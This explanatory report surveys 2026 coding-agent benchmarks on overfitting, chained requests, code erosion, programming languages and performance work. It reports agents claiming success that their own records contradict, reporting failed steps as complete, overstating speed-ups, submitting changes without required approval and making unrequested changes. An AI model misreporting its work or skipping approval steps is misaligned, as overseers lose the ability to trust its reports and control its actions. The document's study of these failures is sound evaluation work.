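Some requests can't come with a full set of tests, even if the user knows exactly what they want. Suppose the manager of the sports hall wants an agent to answer emails about bookings. The manager can describe the job and supply two sample emails, but can't write out every email customers might send.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 25 tasks to build or improve other agents. Ten were to build a new agent, ten to add features to an existing one, and five to raise a score on an existing benchmark. For the first 20, the coding agent had a written requirement and two sample cases, and it could test its work on those cases and get a score. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six cases the coding agent hadn't seen, which covered things that were in the requirement but not in the samples.

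The best average on the unseen cases was 19.1 out of 100 for new agents and 31.6 for added features. Good results on the two samples hardly predicted success on the unseen cases, where new agents that had scored 90 or more on the samples averaged 9.9. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026), 20 of the 50 attempts to build a new agent scored zero.

In the email example, an agent that overfitted would answer the two sample emails well but mishandle a request to move a booking, even though the manager's description covered it. Wang, Qian and colleagues repeatedly found this kind of overfitting. They also found code that looked complete but did no work when it ran, and claims of success that the agent's own records contradicted. Supplying more samples, telling the coding agent to test its work and allowing more time all changed the scores, but they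 stayed low.

The scoring is strict. An agent gets zero for any case where it fails to start or exceeds its time limit, and a language model grades the rest. The finished agents all ran on a model the researchers chose, so that model may have caused some of their mistakes. Neither point easily explains a fall from 90 to 9.9. The practical lesson for users is to hold back some examples and try them only when the agent reports that it has finished.

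### How far simulated colleagues resemble real ones

SWE-CoWork's 8% doesn't estimate how often an agent would finish its work in a real team. *CoworkerBench* (2026) notes that SWE-CoWork's simulated colleagues answer a question if it gives enough context. A real colleague might answer from memory and get it wrong, or take a week to reply, which would make the job harder. But a real colleague might also mention the 24-hour refund rule without being asked, or notice that a half-finished version uses the old rule.

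Benchmark designers can control what a simulated colleague knows and does, and check each reply against its instructions. *CoworkerBench* compares such methods and points out that they don't measure how realistic the simulated people are. A better test would replace some of the simulated colleagues with real people and see whether the agents' results changed. Until someone does that for SWE-CoWork, its figures on obtaining information are less certain than its result with full requirements, because that result hardly depends on how the colleagues behave.

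Real colleagues also have authority over parts of the work. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026), four or five agents act for different people on each of 250 bug fixes. Only one may edit the code, another must approve the change, and a third runs the tests and submits it. The best team fixed 35.2% of the bugs. Depending on the model, 63% to 81% of the runs that completed every required step submitted a fix that failed the hidden tests. An approval from another agent is therefore weak evidence that a change works. But the agents saw only a cut-down copy of each project, typically four files, so missing code may have caused some of the failures.

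Models also handled missing approvals differently. When a fault kept some of the approving agents from reading their records, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 waited until they ran out of turns, while teams of GPT-6.1 Sol usually submitted the change without the approval. A company might prefer the delay for a payment system and the unapproved change for an internal report.

The strongest models can finish most of their work in some simulated companies. *ORGWorld* (2026) gives an agent a nine-hour day of office work with 15 simulated colleagues, and counts the day as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the 56 days and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The work isn't programming, so these rates aren't comparable with SWE-CoWork's, but they make it less likely that simulated colleagues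 alone explain the low completion rates there.

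## Can agents keep building on their own code?

Agents build well on their own earlier code when it is correct, but they rarely notice errors in it. The leading agents of late 2026 complete about 95% of small, clearly specified requests on sound code. When they work through 20 such requests in a row without supervision, only about half of the projects fully work at the end.

### Twenty requests in a row

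In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured this with a benchmark called BOBA-Bench. They took 280 chains of changes from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each chain consists of 20 consecutive changes by the project's own developers. For each change, a language model turned the developers' new tests into a written request, and the tests themselves served as the hidden tests. The developers' version of a typical change touched 73 lines.

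The agent works on the first request and submits its code. The next request opens a new conversation on the project as the agent left it. The agent doesn't see the earlier requests or the hidden test results, and isn't told that the requests form a chain. After each submission, the researchers run the hidden tests for every request so far, and the chain continues whether or not the code passes. A submission that fails the hidden tests for its own request is a silent miss, because the agent has reported the work as done with no warning that it is wrong.

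Ten models attempted every chain eight times. The results include four success rates that are easy to confuse.

| What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|
| A single request, starting from the developers' own working code | about 95% |
| A request inside a chain | 66–84%, depending on the model |
| A chain whose final code passes every test | 51% |
| A chain with no failure at any point | 39% |

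The second rate understates how well the agents handle individual requests, because it appears to count a request as failed when an older fault is still in the project. New failures appeared at only 8.6% of requests. At another 18.3%, the only failures were earlier ones that remained.

| Model | Chains fully working at the end | Chains with no failure on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% |
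| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% |

### How small failure rates compound

Failures compound over a chain of requests as they do over a job with many requirements. An agent that fails 5% of requests has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting through 20 in a row. This formula closely predicts the share of chains without any failure. Opus 5.5 failed about 2.8% of the requests it reached without an earlier failure. At that rate, 57% of its chains should have had no failures, and 56% of its first attempts had none. For Opus 4.8, which failed about 6%, the formula predicts 29%, and the actual share was 28%.

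Chains get a little harder as they go on. For every model, the rate of first failures was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five, and for Opus 5.5 it rose from 1.9% to 3.5%. But chains fail mostly because a small risk is repeated 20 times. To complete 20 requests without a failure 90% of the time, an agent could fail only about one request in 190. A long time horizon does not guarantee that level of reliability, because it measures success on separate tasks.

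The share of chains that work at the end, 51%, also depends on whether later requests happen to fix earlier failures, so the formula does not explain it. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again, typically one or two requests later. Of the 1,697 first attempts in which something broke, 360 ended with every test passing.

Bad tests caused some of the recorded failures. A language model reran the doubtful cases and classified 795 of the 4,787 failed requests, about one in six, as having hidden tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. Lowering a 5% failure rate by a sixth would raise the chance of 20 successes in a row from 36% to 43%, so bad tests probably explain only a small part of the problem.

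### Undoing its own work

Agents often fail by breaking something that used to work. These regressions made up 44% of first failures, and 85% of them broke something that an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed. In 38.5% of first failures, the new feature passed all its tests and only older behaviour broke, so a user who tried only the new feature would have found nothing wrong.

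Cuadron and Gupta trace one case in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 added three decorators, which are labels programmers put above a function to change how the program treats it. Each one alone could turn a function into a command. Request 9 required all three to work together on one function.

GPT-5.6 Sol started request 9 by checking the project's history for older behaviour it should preserve. It found that the decorators had been added only in the latest change, its own work on request 8, and concluded there was nothing to preserve. Its new version made the combination work but stopped two of the decorators from working alone. The 41 existing tests for that part of the project passed, the agent submitted its code, and the two decorators stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

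In the real project, the developers' tests from request 8 would have exposed the mistake. BOBA-Bench never adds its hidden tests to the agent's copy of the project, and agents seldom write their own. In a sample of earlier runs, agents wrote test files, including temporary ones, in 10% of the successful requests and 22% of the missed ones.

Keeping the earlier tests could make a large difference. When Cuadron and Gupta made them visible in a side experiment, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models with reliable data. Raising the success rate from 94% to 98% per request, for example, would raise the chance of 20 successes in a row from 29% to 67%. Part of the measured gain came from the tests revealing function names that the next request's tests also used. Still, a team that adds good tests with every change should probably expect better results than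 BOBA-Bench's 51%.

The agents' own checks helped very little. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. An agent that has misunderstood a request will usually write tests with the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass them.

Forgetting may also contribute, since an agent that remembered request 8 would have been less likely to decide that nobody needed it. In earlier runs, where one conversation lasted for the whole chain, Fable 5 passed every request in 66% of chains. When each request started a new conversation, it did so in 36% of its first attempts. For GPT-6 Astra the figures were 52% and 36%. Cuadron and Gupta warn that results from the two set-ups are not interchangeable, so this comparison is rough.

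### Is it the mistakes or the code?

Later requests might fail because agents write code that is hard to build on, or because the code contains mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta tested the first explanation by giving an agent the same request on two working versions of a project. One was written by the project's developers and the other by the agent, which had retried each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests.

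The models extended the agent's code almost as easily as the developers' code. Across 11 models, success was on average 1 point lower on the agent's code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

Undetected mistakes did much more damage. After such a mistake, the researchers compared how the agent did on the next request when it started from its own faulty code and when it started from the developers' code. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, to avoid counting the old mistake twice.

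| Model | Failures on the developers' code | Failures after a silent miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The first two models failed about twice as often on the faulty code, and Kimi K3 failed more than four times as often. Fable 5's difference could still be due to chance. Without this comparison, the effect would have looked larger for the first two models, because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder than average.

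The damage seems reversible. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, it failed the next request between 3% and 12% of the time, about as often as when there had been no mistake. The repaired mistakes may have been the easier ones, so this comparison is weaker than the one in the table.

### Can another agent catch the mistake?

A natural solution is to have a second agent review each change. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. On average, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

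The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. They accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with only 37 to 52% of other models'.

Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer. It rejected about 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. In ordinary use, far fewer than half of submissions are wrong, so a larger share of its rejections would be mistaken. If 50 of 1,000 submissions contained a mistake, Opus 5.5 would reject about 12 of those and about 74 of the 950 correct ones. It would miss the other 38, and only about one rejection in seven would be justified.

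These cases were unusually hard because the agent that made each mistake had already missed it. They are also the cases that matter, since a review is useful only if it finds faults the first agent would not have fixed.

A reliable check from outside helps more, even if it gives almost no detail. In another experiment, whenever tests failed after a request, the agent got a message that verification had failed, the original request again, and one chance to repair the code. This raised the average share of fully working chains from 51% to 59%, with gains ranging from 22 points for GLM-5.3 to 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke by 3 to 9 points, perhaps because the agent started each repair without remembering how it had written the code.

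A developer who tries the agent's code and reports what went wrong should get better results than one who keeps replying that it doesn't work. When the message named the failing tests, Opus 5.5 fixed 44.5% of its failures in one round. When the message said only that the code didn't work, the model fixed 16.8% after one round and 28.8% after four.

A checker that rejects correct work does little harm if it does so rarely. In a test on 100 chains, Opus 5.5 finished 76% with an accurate checker, 71% when the checker rejected one in ten correct submissions, and 67% when it rejected half of them. Without a checker, it finished 69%. A team that requires outside checks can therefore use an imperfect checker, but not one that rejects as much correct work as the GPT reviewers did.

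### Longer steps and harder projects

BOBA-Bench's projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code before their first chain, and all are in Python. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has 69 much larger tasks across nine programming languages. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, and the agent gets two to four hours per step. As in BOBA-Bench, the agent starts each step from its own earlier code. It solves a task only if it passes every step.

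Nine models attempted each task four times. Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of steps and solving 18.5% of tasks. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were never solved by any model.

| Kind of work | What the agent does | Tasks | Solved, average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Makes an existing library faster without changing its output | 18 | 15.0% |
| Migration | Moves an old application to newer technology, stage by stage | 13 | 13.9% |
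| New features | Adds the features of a real project's successive releases | 18 | 5.1% |
| Version upgrade | Builds software for one version of a standard or tool, then updates it for each later version | 20 | 2.9% |

Fable 5.1 solved 45.8% of the optimisation tasks and 1.3% of the version upgrades. One reason for the difference may be that most failed optimisation steps produced code that was correct but too slow, which doesn't mislead the agent in the next step as incorrect code might. The library's output was still correct in 94% of optimisation steps.

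Version upgrades also require the agent to change some old behaviour while preserving the rest. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and upgrades it from version 5.1 to 5.5. Version 5.3 changes the results of some arithmetic, so interpreter code that was correct in the previous step becomes wrong.

However, the first step of a version upgrade is already very hard. The agent starts with no code, and the reference solution for the first step of the PHP task has about 37,000 lines. Agents that fail at this step have no earlier code to build on, so the low solve rate reflects the size of the initial job as well as the difficulty of upgrading.

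Across all tasks, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Mistakes inherited from earlier steps could explain much of that difference, but so could some tasks being hard at every step. Opus 5.5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks, as in SWE-CoWork. If its steps had passed or failed independently, it would have solved only about 1% of eight-step tasks. Cuadron and Gupta tested later steps on correct code, but Zeng and colleagues did not, so they can't separate the two causes.

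The agents rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or missing feature and stopped anyway, usually with more than an hour left.

Successful runs differed from failed ones mainly in how the agent checked its work. In a task to build software for encrypted connections, Opus 5.5 found and built an independent test suite, then fixed the faults it revealed. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon tested its code against only one existing program. In another task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In a successful run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed it.

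### Code that gets harder to change

Code that works can still be hard to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem as well as correctness. The agent builds 36 Python programs from scratch, each in 3 to 8 stages, for a total of 196 stages. One program is a tool that searches Python files, which the agent then extends to other programming languages and more complicated searches. The instructions specify what each program must do but not how to organise the code, so the agent has to build on its own early design.

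One measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. The other, structural erosion, is the share of the program's complexity that sits in a few complicated functions. The researchers first give each function *f* a weight:

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{complexity}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}.$$

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every "if" and every loop. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with complexity above 10.

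Suppose the booking software's monthly export is one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16. Its mass is 16 × 10 = 160. The rest of the program is four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4 and a mass of 4 × 5 = 20. Erosion is 160/240, or 67%. If a developer split the export into four functions like the others, erosion would fall to zero, even though the program would do the same work. In a small program, a single function can therefore change the score a lot.

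Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity increased during 75.5%. In one project, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Seven options each had their own copy of nearly the same code.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 human-maintained Python projects.

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
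|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion increased | 77% | 53% |

Erosion also grew five times as fast per stage in the agents' programs as it did between sampled versions of the human projects. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because each stage adds a substantial feature, while a human commit may change only a few lines. The difference in average erosion does not depend on the size of these steps, but it still compares new programs with established projects.

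None of the 15 models in the original study completed all the stages of any program. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of stages. The scoring is strict because the hidden tests cover many unusual cases and include the tests from every earlier stage, so a model that leaves one mistake unfixed also fails every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed the basic tests in 66.8% of stages.

Newer models have hardly improved on that result. On the November 2026 leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra scores 16.3%, only three more stages than GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 scores 14.3% at medium reasoning effort and 12.8% at a higher setting. Snorkel AI helped fund the benchmark.

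Opus 5.5 wrote better-structured code with more effort. Its erosion fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.495 at the higher setting, which cost about four times as much per stage. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity fell to 0.158 at its higher setting, below the human average in the original study, but its erosion was still 0.56. The latest models can write concise code and still put too much of the logic in a few functions.

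### HumanLayer's abandoned codebase

The software company HumanLayer let agents work with little supervision for three or four months, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*. The team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover from it. The codebase grew to 30,000 to 40,000 lines, with four processes that communicated through several channels, and the team abandoned all of it.

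Dex Horthy, HumanLayer's founder, argues that agents copy the patterns they find in a project, so one poor decision soon becomes the norm. That is plausible, since agents read existing code before they write more. But the experiment had no comparison team and no published measurements. HumanLayer also sells software for supervising coding agents, so the result suits its business, and the article promotes a conference talk by Horthy. The story shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does or whether a team of people would have avoided it.

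### One problem or two?

Undetected mistakes and decaying structure look like separate problems over the 20 or so changes these benchmarks cover. In BOBA-Bench, agents did almost equally well on their own verified code and on the developers' code, even after 14 earlier requests. If poor structure were already causing many failures, they should have done clearly worse on their own code.

SlopCodeBench also has more direct evidence on whether tidier code brings fewer mistakes. Orlanski and colleagues told three GPT models to avoid common kinds of bloated code. Erosion fell by 34 to 58%, but the share of stages passed also fell, by an average of 2.4 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, erosion dropped from 0.49 to 0.21 and the pass rate from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most of the models, the code started out cleaner with the instructions but then got worse at a similar rate as without them.

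BOBA-Bench may understate the harm from poor code structure. Its chains start from code that people wrote, so the agent inherits a human design. For each model, the comparison also excludes between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects because the agent could not produce a verified version, even with retries. If poor structure caused these failures, the comparison omits the cases where structure mattered most.

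Over a longer period, poor structure could also cause silent misses. The duplicated month-end rule in the booking software does no harm while the invoice and export copies are both correct. But if the hall changes its accounting month a year later, an agent might update the invoice copy and not find the export copy.

Mistakes and poor structure also need different remedies. An outside check can catch the wrong export, but not the duplicated rule while both copies still agree. Somebody has to notice the duplication and ask for a cleanup, which good tests make safer. Researchers could find out when poor structure starts to cause mistakes by running much longer chains, repairing every mistake along the way, and tidying the code in only half of the chains.

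## Do the programming language and technical field matter?

The programming language matters less than it used to. On small, well-defined problems, recent agents succeed about as often in a fairly rare language as in Python, though they take more work to do it. The technical field still matters a lot. In performance work, for example, agents often fail when they try to speed up ordinary projects. But on a set of tasks where every attempt is scored, the best agent can beat published researchers' code more than half the time.

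### Common and rare languages

In 2025, Gu, Jain and colleagues argued in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* that models are weak in rare languages and specialised libraries because their training data contains few examples of them. The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, has about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, but only 12 of Rust and even less of OCaml.

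In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) gave five models the same 100 programming-contest problems in all four languages. The agents could see and run every test. Success rates hardly depended on the language, except that Google's small Gemma model did much worse in OCaml. The amount of text the models produced varied more. The table gives the output tokens for three of the models as a multiple of the number used for the same problem in Python.

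| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |

Gemma's figures for Java and Rust could be due to chance. All five models used more tokens for OCaml than for Python, between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many.

Much of the extra work went into code that didn't compile. Qwen typically took one turn to write its first correct solution in Python and six in OCaml. Some agents worked out the solution in Python before writing it in the unfamiliar language.

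Scarce training data explains only part of the pattern. The Stack v2 has about 17 times as much Java as Rust, yet Qwen's costs were the same in both languages. The 2025 argument about scarce data still helps to explain why OCaml is expensive, but it is no longer a reason to expect a good agent to fail on problems of this size.

Languages are harder to compare on real projects, because each language comes with different projects and bugs. *SWE-Trail* (2026) reports results on 300 bug-fixing tasks in nine languages. Its best agent fixed 75.2% of the Rust bugs and 72.9% of the Java bugs, but only 37.3% of the Go bugs. Go is widely used, so the Go tasks may be harder. The agent also scored 12 percentage points higher in C than one of the study's baselines, although only 3 of the 300 issues used to collect its training data were in C. The difference is only three or four tasks per run, so it is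 weak evidence that skill carries over between languages.

On long tasks, agents do badly in nearly every language. *LoLBench* (2026) tests agents on large additions to big software systems. For six of its seven language groups, the median agent completed no tasks. Agents did somewhat better in Python, C/C++ and Rust, but the harness could matter as much as the language. Claude Opus 5 completed 32% of the Python tasks in the Claude Code harness and 8% in the OpenCode harness.

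### Languages almost nobody uses

A stronger test of the training-data argument is a language in which almost nobody writes real software. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested agents in four such languages, all invented as jokes or puzzles, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. One, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. The agents got 80 short problems per language, such as sorting a list of numbers. They could run their code as often as they liked but had three chances to pass the hidden tests for each problem.

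| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Four unusual languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

These agents scored within 7 points of one another on ordinary Python bugs but were 88 points apart in the unusual languages. A standard benchmark could therefore badly mislead a team that works in its own in-house language.

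The two best agents succeeded largely by not writing Brainfuck themselves. In Brainfuck, a plus sign adds one to a number in memory and a full stop prints the character with that number. The letter A is number 65, so printing it can take 65 plus signs and a full stop. It is easy to miscount those by hand, but one line of Python writes them correctly:

```python
print("+" * 65 + ".")
```

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote much larger Python programs of this kind, with named pieces for jobs such as arithmetic that they reused across problems. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters directly in Brainfuck, and the program failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29.

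Explaining the method to weaker agents didn't help much. With written advice, Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. With a small library of working Python helpers, it solved 64, as many as Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. This suggests that working tools would help a company with an in-house language more than written advice would, if its agent is good enough to use them.

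These results show that a strong agent can make up for a lack of examples when the language is simple and it can run its code immediately. They are weaker evidence for how an agent would do with a large, poorly documented specialised library, or with a configuration language whose settings only take effect on a live server.

Wider coverage also seems to reveal larger differences between models on more ordinary work. Cognition compared six models on both versions of FrontierCode. Their scores were within 8 points of one another on version 1.1 but spanned 22 points on the broader version 2.0. The larger tasks and stricter grading of version 2.0 may explain part of the wider gap.

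### Specialist knowledge and private code

Some programming problems depend on knowledge from outside programming. Turkish, for instance, has a dotted i, whose capital is İ, and a dotless ı, whose capital is I. If booking software converts names to capitals by English rules before comparing them, a search for "ipek" won't find a customer registered as "İpek".

*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks of this kind in ten human languages, all written by native-speaking programmers. The best of six leading models passed 63.1% of them. The models also ranked differently than on general coding benchmarks, so a team with users in Turkey or Japan can't rely on a general ranking to choose an agent.

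Scientific work is harder still. Terminal-Bench's first set of 70 scientific tasks covers fields such as biology, physics and engineering. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 30% of them.

Companies' private code is another setting where a model can't have seen the answer in public. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed code from real businesses and gave agents tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1, working in Claude Code, did best, completing 38.8% of its attempts. That figure is based on only ten tasks, so a single task could change it by up to ten percentage points.

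The low scores in these three areas fit the argument that models struggle where examples are scarce, but they don't confirm it. None of these benchmarks includes an equally difficult set of ordinary tasks for comparison, whereas Wu and colleagues had one for programming languages. A tax calculation, for example, may be hard because the rules are complicated, whether or not the code is public.

### Do agents' speed-ups work?

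The evidence on how well agents handle performance work seems contradictory. Projects on GitHub merged agents' performance changes less often than any other kind, but in Multi-step SWE, agents solved more optimisation tasks than any other kind.

*Merged, Not Measured* has the most detailed evidence from GitHub. It identified 1,262 performance fixes that six agents had submitted by October 2025. Projects had decided on 1,105 of them and merged 57% of those.

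One of the merged fixes was for Cal.com, which makes booking software. The page that lists free time slots took about six seconds to calculate them when a calendar had hundreds of date ranges. Devin replaced a slow search through all the slots with a faster one, and reported that the time fell to about 70 milliseconds. It also added a test that fails if the calculation takes more than two seconds. That test would catch a return to the old code, but the new code could become more than 25 times slower and still pass. A maintainer merged the fix after about an hour, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

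Maintainers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected fixes and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. So the researchers ran some of the fixes themselves.

They started with 30 rejected fixes whose authors had reported a measurement, 23 of which would run. If $r_c$ is the claimed speed-up and $r_m$ the measured one, a claim held when

$$r_m - 1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(r_c - 1).$$

A fix with a claimed threefold speedup had to achieve at least a twofold speedup. The researchers also ran 30 merged fixes, using a different procedure.

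| Result | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up held | 6 | 18 |
| Faster, but by less than claimed | 4 | 3 |
| No clear gain, slower or broken | 13 | 9 |

Six of the rejected fixes made the program slower. One was described as two to seven times faster but took two and a half times as long on a list of 1,000 file paths. Another, also for Cal.com, was 25% slower and returned only half the available time slots for one time zone.

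The table doesn't show that maintainers are good at spotting fixes that work. The researchers chose the merged fixes partly because they were easy to run. They ran each merged fix 12 times at each of three sizes, but each rejected fix only three times. For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, a Claude agent had to invent the workload, and a fix that helps a busy website could look useless on a small invented example.

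The number of items can even determine whether an agent's change makes code faster or slower. In a Java library, an agent replaced a search that looks at every item in turn with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the list. The new code was 9% slower with the four items in the agent's own test, but almost five times as fast with 600 items. However, binary search only works on a list sorted in the expected order, so the new code could miss an item if the program had added the items in descending order, which the maintainers later had to fix.

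Of the 30 merged fixes, 14 changed what the program did in ways not described in the pull request. One affected a rate limiter, which protects a service by blocking anyone who sends too many requests. After the fix, it could let a blocked user back in once more than 1,024 users were active. A change meant only to improve speed can therefore weaken security, and a speed test won't detect this.

### Beating researchers' own code

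Agents have done much better on optimisation when they could measure their progress against a clear goal. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley and other universities, contains 48 tasks, all but one of them from published computer science papers. For each paper, the researchers deleted the part of the code that contained the main idea, and the agent has to write a replacement that does better than the original.

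The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit a version at any time, usually up to 100 times on tasks that don't need a graphics processor, and gets a score each time. At the end it picks one version, which a separate program compares with the authors' code on cases the agent hasn't seen. To pass, that version has to meet the target on every measure in every case.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed. On the later leaderboard described in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026), two Gemini 4 models are close behind with 26 each. Each model attempted each task only once, so Opus 5.5's 58% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and its two-task lead means little.

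On some tasks, an agent can "beat" the authors without doing better on every measure. One such task is to speed up a program that generates video. The agent's version must take at most 96% of the time the authors' code takes, but its picture quality can be very slightly worse. Most agents met the speed target on every clip, but none met all the quality targets. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with videos that were better than the authors' on average, but it failed on two clips. As with the merged fixes on GitHub, making the program faster was easier than doing so without making anything else worse.

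Some solutions contained real ideas. In one task, a person looks up an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which entry it was. The original version sends a long list of values with every answer, and the person doesn't need most of them. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the list with two checksums, a method that some disk systems use to recover lost data. According to Faisal, this made each lookup 27% smaller. Most agents passed this task, but none of the others that passed saved nearly as much.

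As with MirrorCode, the models may have seen the original code in training. That would make the code easier to match, but the agent would still need to improve on it.

### Does a measurable target explain the difference?

A measurable target probably explains part of the difference, but these two studies can't show how much, because they differ in several other ways.

| | Performance fixes on GitHub | FrontierCS 2 |
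|---|---|---|
| Agents | Six agents, up to October 2025 | 12 models, October 2026 |
| Who chose what to improve | The agent or its user | Researchers, from published papers |
| Feedback | Whatever the agent measured itself | A score for each version submitted |
| Time allowed | Unknown | Five hours |
| Who decided on success | A maintainer or the agent's own user | A program, using cases the agent hadn't seen |

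The best evidence that measurement helps comes from an earlier experiment that *Merged, Not Measured* cites. When Garg and colleagues (2025) had an agent measure the speed of its own fixes for 81 performance bugs, its success rate rose from 3% to 20%.

The model matters at least as much. In 2025, Shetty and colleagues also judged agents by measured speed and found that they solved fewer than 5% of 102 optimisation tasks. On the FrontierCS 2 leaderboard, where models had the same target and the same five hours, five models passed between 22 and 28 tasks, and none of the other 15 passed more than 11. A clear target seems to help mainly the models that are good enough to use it.

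The effect of extra time also depends on the model. When Mang and colleagues limited how much each run could cost, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, did best at the lowest limits, and Opus 5.5 did best at the highest. The GitHub data don't record how long agents worked, so some of the failed fixes may have come from agents that stopped after a few minutes.

The agents on GitHub also had to find something worth speeding up, whereas in FrontierCS 2 researchers had already found a problem worth solving and decided how to measure it. In one GitHub project, Copilot cut a program's load time from 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing some of the work. The measurement was probably correct, but the maintainer rejected the change because every session needed that work soon afterwards, so users would have gained nothing.

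A developer can do the same for an agent before asking it to speed something up. For the booking software, that could mean a test with as many bookings as the busiest hall has, a check that the new code returns the same time slots as the old, and a second set of bookings that the agent never sees. The developer should also decide what matters besides speed. In a FrontierCS 2 task to design a circuit that sorts network traffic, Opus 5.5 produced the fastest design, but it was also the largest of those that passed, because the score didn't include size.

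## How much changes from one model generation to the next?

A new model usually scores higher than the one it replaces, but how much higher depends heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 21 percentage points higher than Sol on the newest version of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, but only one point higher on an older version. Benchmark makers also keep changing their tests, so part of a rise in scores can come from an easier or better-built test.

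### Three versions of FrontierCode

On FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of whether code is good enough to merge, the best score rose by 20 points in under five months. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the main set, which contains the 100 hardest of the 150 tasks. In October, Cognition reported 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark (1.0 and 1.1), so they may not be directly comparable.

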